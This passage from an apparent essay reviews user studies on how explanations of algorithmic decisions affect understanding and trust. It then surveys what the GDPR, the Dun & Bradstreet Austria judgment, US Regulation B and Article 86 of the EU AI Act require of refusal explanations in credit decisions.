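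Every participant also assumed at some point that the recommender used information it didn't have, such as the tone of the singer's voice, although all of them had a full list of its inputs. This is the opposite of what Harding and colleagues' theory of explanation suggests, which is that people take an unmentioned cause to be absent. Perhaps the participants knew what matters to them in a song and expected the system to use it too.

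### Grades that were lower than expected

Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied online learners whose course certificates depended on their essay grades. Learners graded one another's essays, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for harsh, generous and unreliable graders. Kizilcec randomly assigned 103 learners to see one of three explanations on the same page as their grade, then immediately asked how well they understood the grading, how fair and accurate they thought it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Their average answer was used as a trust score from 0 to 6.

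Learners had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec could tell whose grade had come out more than two points below what they expected:

| Explanation | Trust, lower grade than expected | Trust, other learners |
|---|---|---|
| The grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Also how the algorithm adjusts grades | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Also the individual peer grades and their adjustment | 2.77 | 3.89 |

In the first and third rows, disappointed learners trusted the system about one standard deviation less than the others did, a large gap. In the middle row there was no gap. Across all learners, the amount of information had no significant effect on trust.

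This fits the idea that explanations answer contrastive questions. Disappointed learners had a foil, the higher grade they had given themselves, whereas those who got roughly the grade they expected had little reason to ask why.

It is less clear why the extra information in the third row undid the benefit. Kizilcec suggests that it may have confused people, who rated their understanding lower than those given the medium explanation did, or that it may have turned their attention from the fairness of the procedure back to the disappointing result. The medium explanation also included a reassurance that the algorithm corrected for bias, which might have worked just as well if it had been false.

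Lower trust is not necessarily a bad result. Someone who sees from the individual grades that the graders disagreed wildly has a good reason to trust the final grade less. Kizilcec measured how much learners trusted their grades but did not test whether that trust was warranted.

### Seeing the weights of a price model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether users who can see how a model works are better at spotting its mistakes, as many people assume. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model added up an amount for each feature, much as Ana's lender adds up points, with $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

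Some participants saw these weights and others saw only the predicted price. The model used two features for some people and eight for others, but the researchers chose apartments for which the two versions nearly always gave the same rounded price. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. A comparison group had no model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate. People who could see the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, by about 0.9 standard deviations (converted from the published test statistic). But on ordinary apartments they followed the model no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model,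 although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. They did report slightly more confidence in their model than that group did (0.25 points on a five-point scale).

The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model overpriced it because it gave so much weight to bathrooms. People who could see the weights stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who couldn't. By the same conversion, the difference was small, at about 0.2 standard deviations. It was about 0.3 in a second experiment, in which 750 people judged apartments with more typical American prices.

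In the third experiment, about 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw a model, and then revised their estimates. The researchers calculated the "weight of advice":

|u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|

Here u₁ is the person's first estimate, u₂ is the revised one and m is the model's prediction. Someone who adopts the prediction scores 1, and someone who moves halfway towards it scores 0.5. The score was about the same whether people saw the weights of the simple model or only the output of the eight-feature one. This time, seeing the weights didn't make people worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

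The researchers suspected that the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself, and that making an estimate first had forced them to look at it. To test this, they warned half of the 800 people in the fourth experiment that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, seeing the weights led unwarned people to correct the model less, by about 0.35 standard deviations, but it made no significant difference among those who were warned.

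For someone who has to decide quickly, such as the nurse with a triage alert, a warning that a case is unusual may therefore be more useful than an explanation of the model. The software must be able to recognise unusual cases, and an unusual patient is much harder to recognise than an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom.

### Why the studies disagree about amount

The fullest explanations helped the listeners in Kulesza and colleagues' study, reduced trust among Kizilcec's disappointed learners, and made Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' participants slightly worse at noticing errors. The results differ partly because each study added a different kind of information. The listeners got an overview of how the parts of the system connected, the learners got raw data about their own case, and the participants in the third study got numbers that applied to every case.

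The participants also had different amounts of time and different reasons to pay attention. The music sessions lasted up to two hours, and a researcher kept asking people why the system had chosen each song. The learners read a single web page. The apartment buyers were online workers who received a flat fee of $1 to $2.50 regardless of how well they did.

The outcomes also differed, and the results are easier to reconcile if we consider only understanding. People understood more when they got more information they could absorb, such as the overview of the recommender or two weights for an apartment. People who saw eight weights for the price model were worse at predicting it than any other group, and the learners who saw the most data felt they understood the grading less.

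Noticing a model's mistake takes a different skill from predicting its output. A person may know exactly how much the model adds to the price for a bathroom and never ask whether a one-bedroom apartment should have three. But the researchers had used the visible weights to work out which apartments the model would overprice. The weights distracted users in a hurry but helped people who had time to look for faults, which is a good reason to give auditors more information than users.

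This interpretation rests on three studies that differed in many ways at once. A firmer answer would require a single experiment that varied the time available and measured understanding, trust and decisions in the same people. The three studies don't support giving any fixed number of causes, such as the recommended maximum of four reasons in a guideline for American credit refusals.

### Explanations that are partly wrong

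Explanations of real models are seldom perfectly faithful. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this inaccuracy matters to the people who read them, using an invented classifier whose true reasons they knew. It sorted wavy lines on a graph into two classes according to what happened in one stretch of the line. Participants saw each line with part of it highlighted, as if by a tool that marks the important part of an input, and predicted the class.

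The 200 participants were in four groups of about 50, for which the highlighting overlapped with the stretch that really mattered by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Everyone had 20 practice rounds in which they learned the classifier's answer, and then 20 test rounds in which they didn't.

People given explanations with 70% or 55% overlap predicted the classifier less accurately than people given perfect explanations (100%), but those at 55% did no worse than those at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Less accurate explanations mainly reduced the number of people who worked out the pattern, rather than making everyone's predictions slightly worse. Even with perfect explanations, only some people predicted much better than chance.

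Researchers who develop explanation methods often compete over small improvements in faithfulness scores, and these results suggest that readers may not benefit from all of them. The results don't show that explanations can safely be 15% wrong, because Baer and colleagues varied how much the highlighting overlapped with a single cause. If a rejection letter lists six minor reasons but leaves out the applicant's race, the missing cause matters more than the percentage of causes included.

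The experiment also gives a reason to distrust questionnaires about understanding. People's ratings of the explanations and of their own understanding were related to how well they predicted the classifier, but only in the group with perfect explanations. The people with flawed explanations most needed to realise that they hadn't understood, yet their ratings were a poor guide to whether they had. Some participants also predicted the classifier well but described the wrong pattern when asked what it used, so even good predictions don't guarantee that someone knows the cause.

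### Explaining the difference from a likely mistake

Theories of the foil imply that an explanation should address the alternative the listener has in mind. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested a version of this in which the software predicts that alternative.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. The AI suggests pilates. A one-sided explanation lists the points in favour of pilates: its intensity, benefits and setting. A contrastive explanation starts with the exercise many people would choose, resistance training, and compares the two: resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

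To find the likely mistake, the researchers trained one model on an expert's choices and another on the choices of ordinary people. They compared the two recommended exercises on intensity, goals and preferences, and had GPT-4 put the differences into words. Each participant made 5 decisions alone, then 14 with one of five kinds of help, then 5 more alone. These are the results for the 628 people in the analysis, adjusted for how well they did at the start:

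| Help with the 14 decisions | Correct afterwards, without help |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| AI suggestion with one-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own first choice | 43% |
| Contrast with the exercise most people would choose | 47% |

People who had seen contrasts with the popular choice did 0.35 standard deviations better than those who had seen one-sided explanations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). This effect is modest, but the one-sided explanations had not produced a statistically reliable improvement over no help.

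Contrastive explanations are also shorter and mention two options, and either feature might have helped people learn. Explanations that used a random exercise as the foil had the same form but did only two points better than the one-sided ones, which suggests that form alone achieves little and that the choice of foil matters. This is tentative, because the difference between a random foil and a likely one could have been due to chance (p = 0.09).

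Explanations that used the person's actual choice as the foil did not work best, even though nobody had to guess the foil. Participants felt less competent and less free when the AI criticised a choice they had already made. People in this group also got a one-sided explanation whenever they agreed with the AI, so they saw fewer contrasts than the other participants.

The contrastive explanations improved people's later performance but not their decisions at the time. People with AI help chose correctly 56% of the time when the explanations used the popular foil and 58% of the time when they were one-sided. The AI was right in about 71% of cases. When it was wrong, people with AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. People followed the AI's wrong advice about equally often whichever explanation they saw.

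The design may have made this worse. Whenever the AI was wrong, the foil was an even worse exercise, so the contrast made a bad suggestion look good. Anyone who chooses the foil for someone else can create the same effect on purpose, for example by comparing a poor loan offer with a worse one.

Participants in this study learned about exercise, not about the AI. An equivalent for lending would be a letter to people like Ana who expect that clearing their debts would be enough to get a loan. The letter could explain that missed payments count for much more. No one has tested whether such letters would help applicants, and Buçinca and colleagues expect people to learn less in areas such as hiring, where there are fewer general facts to learn.

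### How people guess the foil

People are usually good at inferring a foil that the questioner hasn't mentioned. In *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, Besch and Gerstenberg (2026) tested how people do this.

They wrote 15 short stories, three versions each of five scenarios, and recruited 200 people. About 50 of them read each story and a why-question such as "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose which of three contrasts the questioner had in mind. For instance, the questioner might wonder why Sally opened the window rather than turning on the air conditioning. The other participants never saw the why-question. They read the same stories and answered one of three other questions:

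- what could happen next (before they learned what Sally did);
- which alternative is closest to what happened;
- what could have happened instead.

For each of the 45 answer options, the researchers compared the percentage of people who chose it as the foil with the percentage who chose it in each of the other groups. The correlation was 0.58 for what could happen next, 0.62 for closeness and 0.82 for what could have happened instead. The last alone accounted for 67% of the variation in the choice of foil, and adding the other two raised this only to 72%.

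The outcome changes which alternative seems worth asking about. In one version of the story, Frank would like cooler air, and the air conditioning would work better than the window. Before anything happens, a reader may well expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the reader knows she was willing to do something about the heat and wonders why she didn't use the air conditioning.

If people choose foils as they did in these stories, software that uses the nearest other outcome as the foil, as Dhurandhar and colleagues' search does, will often pick the wrong one. The outcome closest to Ana's refusal is a referral to the reviewer, but if she didn't know that referrals existed, she was presumably asking why the lender hadn't approved her.

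The high correlation may partly reflect the wording, because "What could have happened instead?" is nearly the same question as "What did the questioner have in mind instead?" The result describes well which alternatives people pick, but it doesn't explain what makes an alternative seem possible in hindsight. Participants also chose from three prepared options and had no tone of voice to help them.

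Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same tasks to four language models, with 50 answers from each model to every question. The table shows how often a model's most frequent foil was also the people's favourite, how far its distribution of answers was from theirs, and how much of the variation in its own foils its answers about what could have happened instead accounted for:

| Model | Same favourite foil (out of 15) | Distance from people's answers (lower is closer) | Variation accounted for |
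|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 12 | 1.65 | 31% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 1.75 | 37% |
| Mistral-7B | 6 | 2.10 | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 2.63 | 3% |

Random guessing would match people's favourite about 5 times out of 15. The distance between one half of the human participants and the other half was 0.86, so even the best model was much further from people than people were from each other. In a stricter analysis of individual choices, none of a model's other answers predicted its foils better than assuming that all three options were equally likely.

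Two of the models are small, most were already fairly old at the time of the study, and all had to answer with a single letter. A current model that can reason before it answers, or ask the user, might do much better. Still, GPT-5.2's answer differed from people's most common answer in a third of the stories. A chatbot that explains a decision should state the foil it has assumed, so that the user can correct it.

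### Who prefers what

Buçinca and colleagues used a single foil for everybody. Ahn and Alikhani (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, looked for differences between people and situations in a survey of 698 American adults. Each person imagined receiving one of six AI outcomes: a loan refusal, a good or bad result from a heart-disease check, a late arrival time from a driving app, or a welcome or unwelcome film recommendation. They then ranked six explanations of it. One listed all the causes. The others made a comparison:

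- with what would have changed the outcome (a counterfactual explanation);
- with the same person at an earlier time;
- with someone who got the opposite outcome;
- with people who got the same outcome, in a brief or a detailed version.

Overall, people ranked the complete list highest for sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and general preference. They found the important information harder to pick out than in the shorter explanations, but felt the complete list helped them understand the decision better. This counts against the common assumption that people always prefer short, contrastive explanations.

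Preferences depended on the situation. For the loan refusal, the counterfactual explanation and the comparison with a successful applicant were the most popular. People liked the full list about as much as a comparison with their usual journey for the late arrival, and about as much as a comparison with someone at low risk for the bad medical result. A refused applicant has an obvious foil and something to do next, which may be why the full list was no longer the most popular there.

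There were small differences between groups of people. For example, more educated participants found the complete list easier to understand. Most links between personal traits, situations and preferences had a strength of around 0.1, where 1 would be very strong. People also disagreed about comparisons in ways that demographic traits would not reveal. In written comments, some objected to any comparison with others because everyone's circumstances are different, while others wanted to know how they compared with similar people.

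About a fifth of the participants explained their preferences by saying which causes they thought were or weren't important. One wrote that "income matters". Asking people which explanations they like can therefore mislead designers. If applicants prefer an explanation that mentions income because they already believe that income matters, they will prefer it even when the model ignored income. Ahn and Alikhani told participants to assume that the explanations were accurate, so the survey can't show whether people would notice a false one.

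In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who scored high on a test of open-minded thinking got 52% of the later decisions right after seeing contrasts with the popular choice, compared with 42% for people who scored low. How much people enjoy thinking hard made no significant difference. The researchers warn that an explanation that helps on average may widen the gap between people who are inclined to consider another view and those who aren't.

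People with less prior knowledge can instead gain more from an explanation. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) tested seven kinds of chart that explanation tools produce, such as maps of the important parts of a picture. When a language model added a written explanation, people rated their own understanding 0.35 points higher and their trust 0.26 points higher on five-point scales. Those who had seen fewer such charts gained more. But these are only ratings, and trust seems to have risen because people felt they understood, so a wrong explanation might have the same effect.

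### Feelings, performance and real stakes

People's opinions of an explanation are often a poor guide to how much it helped them. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, people who felt more competent had not learned more, and people who enjoyed the task more had learned very slightly less (a correlation of −0.09). Those who felt closer to the AI, a measure that included trust, made more correct decisions (0.26) but also followed more of its bad advice (0.22). We would expect this if trust simply makes people agree with the AI, which improves their decisions overall when the AI is usually right but also leads them to accept its mistakes.

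Much of the research nevertheless relies on what people say. The meta-analysis *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025) selected 90 studies from 1,305 candidates. Sixty measured trust with questionnaires, and the other 30 used interviews, observation and similar methods. A correlation between explanations and trust in such studies, however strong, can't establish whether people understood the systems or trusted them at the right times.

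Studies that do measure decisions often find that explanations bring little benefit. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025), a review, describes one in which people working with an AI outperformed the AI alone, but explanations gave them no significant advantage over seeing how confident the AI was. It also cites a survey of such experiments that found inconsistent results for trust, usability, understanding and performance.

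Kizilcec's experiment is the only one in this section that took place where the outcome mattered to the participants. It is therefore the best evidence about how people react to an unwelcome decision, and it suggests that briefly explaining the procedure can preserve their trust. But the experiment was small, and a lender could use the result to reduce complaints as easily as to inform its customers.

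Questionnaire ratings probably differ from performance in real decisions too, because they did in tasks as different as pricing apartments, classifying lines and choosing exercises. People probably also tend to follow bad advice in real decisions, since earlier research that Buçinca and colleagues cite found that experts often rely on AI in much the same way as other people. The effects of the amount of explanation are harder to generalize, because someone whose mortgage is at stake may study eight weights that a worker paid a flat fee would ignore, or may be too upset to read them.

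The gains from contrastive explanations appeared within a single session, and nobody tested whether they lasted. The experiments also provide little evidence about recourse, because the people who preferred a counterfactual explanation of a loan refusal were imagining the refusal. Their answers don't show whether they would have acted on the advice or whether it would have got them the loan.

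## What laws and courts accept as an explanation

European Union and American law both set a minimum for the explanation a lender gives an applicant it refuses, so the lender can't just choose whichever explanation customers seem to like. The two laws have different aims. European judges have asked whether a person could use the explanation to contest the decision, while American rules require the lender to name its main reasons accurately.

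### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect someone, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. If the decision is allowed because a contract requires it or the person has consented, she can ask for human intervention, give her own view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about how much information that meant. The main answer is now the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

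The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused to give or extend a €10-a-month contract to a woman known as CK. The company refused because Dun & Bradstreet (D&B), a credit assessment firm, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough.

D&B sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". Austria's data protection authority ordered the firm to explain more. D&B challenged the order in court, arguing that it could withhold the rest as trade secrets. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK, but the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that D&B had already done enough, although the firm had told her nothing new since the ruling. CK then went to Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to help determine exactly what D&B had to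 disclose.

The expert thought CK needed at least:

- the personal data that D&B had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind her score;
- the value she had received for each factor;
- the exact ranges within which different data receive the same value.

D&B should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after it scored CK, so she could check what it told her. With the same kind of information from her lender, Ana could recalculate her score and see whether the lender had treated other people the same way.

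There was good reason to want a check, because the score D&B had sent CK showed very good credit standing, yet the phone company had received an assessment that she couldn't be relied on to pay €10 a month. D&B seemed to have explained a different outcome from the one that lost her the contract.

### What the Court required

When the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice what "meaningful" meant, the judges compared translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions suggest useful information, the Romanian relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish important information. The English and German words can mean both that the information is easy to understand and that it has some value. The Court decided that these meanings complement each other.

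The Court then reasoned that people can't effectively contest an automated decision if they don't understand the reasons for it, so in paragraph 57 it recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Under paragraph 58, the explanation must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data, and be concise and easy to understand.

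Under paragraph 59, a company can't just send a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The company should find a simple way to convey its rationale or criteria, and need not disclose the full algorithm (paragraph 60). But the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used, and the company can't use the complexity of its system as an excuse for failing to explain (paragraph 61).

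Paragraph 62 suggests that, for credit profiles like CK's, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017.

The Court thus rejected something like Vaassen's list of nodes and accepted information about difference-makers. But it said only that the national court *could* accept counterfactuals, and didn't specify how many a company should give. If Ana's lender told her only that it would have approved her with no missed payments, she wouldn't know that it had also counted her income, debt and time in the job. That seems to fall short of paragraph 61. A short table showing the value each figure needed for approval would satisfy both paragraphs better.

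The judgment also gives CK less power to check an explanation than the expert wanted. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum. It pointed out that another part of Article 15 lets her check whether her personal data are correct, though she could confirm that and still not know whether D&B had described the calculation truthfully.

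The Court was more helpful to her on the two conflicting scores. If D&B had withheld the profile it made for the phone company, she was entitled to see it. D&B would also have to explain why the real result differed from the one it had sent her. That explanation would answer a contrastive question about two actual cases, like "Why did you refuse Ana but approve Bo?"

### Trade secrets

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or personal data about others, must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law had generally denied people access when access would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out this blanket exclusion, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

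This procedure could partly replace the check CK didn't get. An official who has both the formula and the company's explanation can compare them, even if the applicant never sees the formula. But the procedure starts only when a company claims it has something to protect. A false explanation that reveals no secrets could go unchecked unless someone complained.

Counterfactuals should conflict with trade secrets less often, but Barocas and colleagues warned that a person could ask for enough of them to reveal the model.

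### Enforcement in Austria since the judgment

Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about people's right to information on credit scoring. The authority's annual report for 2025 lists an October decision on the same duty to explain the logic of automated decisions.

In another decision, which the privacy group noyb (2025) published in redacted form, the authority found that a company had broken the GDPR by automatically calculating a "RiskIndicator" for a man and passing it on. The company had also failed to tell him about the automated decision-making, explain its logic in an understandable way, or properly answer his request for access to his information.

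An Austrian court dealt with a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the court held that calculating a score counts as automated decision-making if other companies rely substantially on it when deciding on contracts. Otherwise an applicant could easily end up with no explanation, because the agency could say it hadn't made the decision, and a phone company that used the score could say it didn't know how the agency had calculated it.

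These cases mainly concern companies that did not adequately explain their scoring, or denied that they had to. They do less to settle how good an explanation has to be, for instance whether one counterfactual is enough.

### Principal reasons in American credit law

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, is responsible for the rules that implement it, called Regulation B. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

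The CFPB's rule, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, requires lenders to give specific reasons, including the principal ones. A lender can't just cite its internal policies or tell the applicant that she didn't reach the qualifying score. So the lender that refused Ana has to tell her what lowered her score. "Your score was below 30" is not a lawful explanation, even though it is neither too specific nor too general by Yablo's standard.

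The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, advises that giving more than four reasons is not likely to help the applicant. Regulation B itself sets no number, and a lender that uses a scoring system can't leave out any factor that was a principal reason. The commentary cites no evidence for choosing four rather than three or six. For Ana, four reasons would cover everything in the formula, but a bare list of income, debt, employment and missed payments would tell her little she couldn't have guessed.

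The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered, even when an applicant may not see their relevance, as with the age of her car. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant can usually guess whether hers was too short or too long, but not always. Barocas and colleagues imagined a model that marks people down for staying too long in a job. With such a model, the reason "length of employment" could encourage a refused applicant to stay in her job even longer, which would hurt her chances.

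Here is how four possible messages to Ana would probably fare under the two laws:

| Message | Regulation B | GDPR after the 2025 judgment |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was too low" | Not enough | Probably not enough |
| "Missed payments" | Enough if this was the only principal reason | Probably not enough, since she can't tell what other data the lender used |
| The whole formula | Probably not enough, since it doesn't identify the principal reasons | Not enough if the formula is complex |
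| "We would have approved you with no missed payments" | Enough if this was the only principal reason | Possibly enough, especially with similar information about her other figures |

The commentary also covers lenders that combine a score with human judgement. Suppose Ana had scored 35, and the reviewer had then refused her. Because her score fell in a "gray band" where the score alone doesn't decide the application, the lender would have to give reasons from both the scoring and the review. If she had passed the scoring stage and the reviewer had then refused her, the reasons would have to come from the review.

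The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires a lender that relied on a credit score to disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if the number of recent credit inquiries is one of them. Disclosing these factors doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the score rather than the lender's decision. An applicant may therefore receive two lists of reasons in one letter, one for the score and one for the decision.

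### Turning a score into reasons

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose reasons from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or just above the pass mark, or with the average among all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest below the average become the reasons. The lender may use another method if it produces results substantially similar to either of these.

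Suppose that Ana's lender has these averages:

| Factor | Ana's points | Average just above the pass mark | Ana's shortfall | Average of all applicants | Ana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +30 | +33 | 3 | +50 | 20 |
| Debt | −10 | −9 | 1 | −15 | None |
| Years in job | +5 | +10 | 5 | +15 | 10 |
| Missed payments | −20 | −13 | 7 | −8 | 12 |

A lender that gives two reasons would list missed payments and length of employment under the first method, and income and missed payments under the second. Both letters would follow the commentary, but Ana would probably respond to them differently.

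The methods use different foils. The first compares Ana with people who only just got a loan, which comes close to answering why the lender didn't approve her. The second compares her with a typical applicant, who may have scored far more than she needed for approval. The sample credit-scoring letter in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* gives reasons why the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants", so it does include a foil, though a vague one.

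Neither method tests what would have changed the decision. Under the first method, Ana's largest shortfall is for missed payments, but if she matched the average of people who narrowly passed, she would gain only 7 points and go to the reviewer with 32. A lender that gave four reasons by this method would also list her debt, even though paying it all off wouldn't get her approved.

The methods also assume that each factor has its own points. A neural network doesn't assign points, so the lender has to estimate how much each factor contributed. That amount may depend on the other factors, as with the wings in Miller's example of the bee, and if it does, no single ranking of reasons is entirely faithful.

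### Why a generic reason fails

Appendix C includes a checklist of 23 common reasons, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", with a space for others. Lenders may use it, but ticking the closest item isn't enough if the real factor was something else. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references", because an applicant who read "credit references" might waste time getting one from a finance company.

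The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) applied this principle to AI. If an algorithm refuses an applicant because of her profession, a lender that gives "insufficient projected income" as the reason has probably broken the law, even if it believes profession matters only as a predictor of income. The two reasons suggest different changes she could make, and a pay rise in the same profession might not affect the algorithm's decision.

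A reason can also be accurate but too vague. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of the shops she uses, it would probably have to mention the type of shop or goods, or the location, rather than just "purchasing history". The circular cites a 2008 case in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that a credit card company had reduced customers' credit because they used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs. Customers would be unlikely to guess that from "purchasing history". Since lenders don't have to explain why a factor matters, the circular argues that naming an unexpected factor precisely is especially important.

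### American rules since 2025

The CFPB withdrew this circular in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, including Circular 2022-03, under which lenders had to give specific reasons even when their algorithms were too complex for them to understand. The agency explained in the Federal Register (2025) that it now wanted to issue guidance only when it was necessary and would reduce compliance costs, and that it was limiting its enforcement to what the law requires. In that notice, it didn't identify any error in either circular's account of what lenders must tell applicants.

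After the withdrawal, the current rule and commentary still require lenders to give specific and accurate reasons, and choosing the closest item on a checklist is still not enough. But lenders no longer have the official examples of how this applies to AI and unusual data, and the agency that wrote those examples intends to enforce less.

A rule published on 22 April 2026 and in effect since 21 July changed parts of Regulation B but not its rules on refusal notices, as the National Consumer Law Center's critical article *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* confirms. The changes cover unintentional discrimination, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, according to the US Government Accountability Office's report *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026).

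Even so, the new rule may make the notices less useful. Previously, a seemingly neutral criterion could be unlawful if it disadvantaged a protected group without a good business reason. Regulation B now requires proof that the lender intended to treat people differently. A woman who learns that a lender marked her down for an occupation held mostly by women therefore has a weaker case under this law than she would have had before July. She may still have a claim under state law or, for a mortgage, under the Fair Housing Act. A housing group has asked a federal court to cancel the rule, and Ballard Spahr's *Mortgage Banking Update* (2026) reported that the case was on a long schedule.

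### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

The GDPR right that CK used depends on an automated decision. The EU's AI Act adds a right that can also apply when a person makes the decision with help from AI. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, someone can ask for an explanation if three conditions hold:

- an organisation made a decision about her on the basis of output from a "high-risk" AI system in most of the categories listed in the Act's Annex III;
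- the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way;
- she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Annex III covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Article 86 leaves out one Annex III category, critical infrastructure.

The organisation that used the system, not the developer, must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the process and "the main elements of the decision taken". The article doesn't define "main elements", but the phrase refers to the whole decision, not only the AI's output. If Ana scored 35 and the reviewer refused her, the lender would presumably have to explain both how much the score influenced the reviewer and what else led to the refusal. The word "main" also implies that the explanation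 can be partial, but the article doesn't specify which elements may be left out.

EU or national law can exempt some uses of AI from Article 86's duty to explain, or restrict that duty. Article 86 also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so someone entitled under the GDPR to an explanation of a fully automated refusal has to rely on the GDPR instead.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply. A 2026 amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the postponed rules are those in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the postponement doesn't directly cover it. But Article 86 applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed.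 Someone who invoked Article 86 today would probably meet the objection that no system legally counts as high-risk yet, so it is safer to expect it to work from December 2027.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer organisations that had campaigned for the article, worries that it will achieve little without official guidelines. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (January 2026) warns that the article could become a "purely formal obligation". BEUC wants organisations to give explanations without being asked, and to give reasons for any refusal within a short deadline. It also wants people to have a clear way to complain to the authorities about an unsatisfactory explanation.

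BEUC argues that the judgment in CK's case should guide Article 86 as well, since both laws use the word "meaningful" and both exist to protect people's rights. This argument is plausible, and would exclude explanations that consist of a formula. BEUC goes further and asks that explanations help people discover whether the organisation broke the AI Act, for example by using biased data or lacking effective human oversight. Those facts matter to a complaint, but they aren't always causes of the decision. Ana could learn exactly why a lender refused her without learning whether anybody had tested its system properly. Regulators can demand test records directly, and adding them to every letter would make the main reasons harder to find.

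Vaassen's student would also get information too late under all three laws. The GDPR requires organisations to provide some information about the logic of automated decisions when they collect a person's data, but she would get this only when she filled in GOV-1's questionnaire.

### Explanations that people actually receive

It is much easier to find out what a refusal letter should contain than what real letters contain. In CK's case, the best-documented example here, D&B's explanation appears to have described a score that the phone company didn't use. The mismatch emerged because she kept litigating for years over a small phone contract. Most people would presumably have given up, so court cases can't show how common such mistakes are.

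FairPlay, a company that sells software to lenders, said that US lenders widely translate a model's variables into the standard reasons on the CFPB's forms, including variables the forms were not designed for. If so, many applicants may have received the "closest" reason instead of the real one. But FairPlay has a commercial interest in the problem, and it did not audit a sample of letters.

Complaints would be another source of evidence, but people can complain only about faults they notice. An applicant who receives a believable but false reason may never suspect that it is false. Complaints will also be harder for researchers to study because the CFPB has decided to stop publishing consumers' own descriptions of their problems, according to its *Recent updates*.

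An auditor with access to a lender's model could test whether the lender's refusal letters are faithful by varying refused applicants' data and checking especially for influential factors the letters omit. Letters that pass this audit might still not help anyone.

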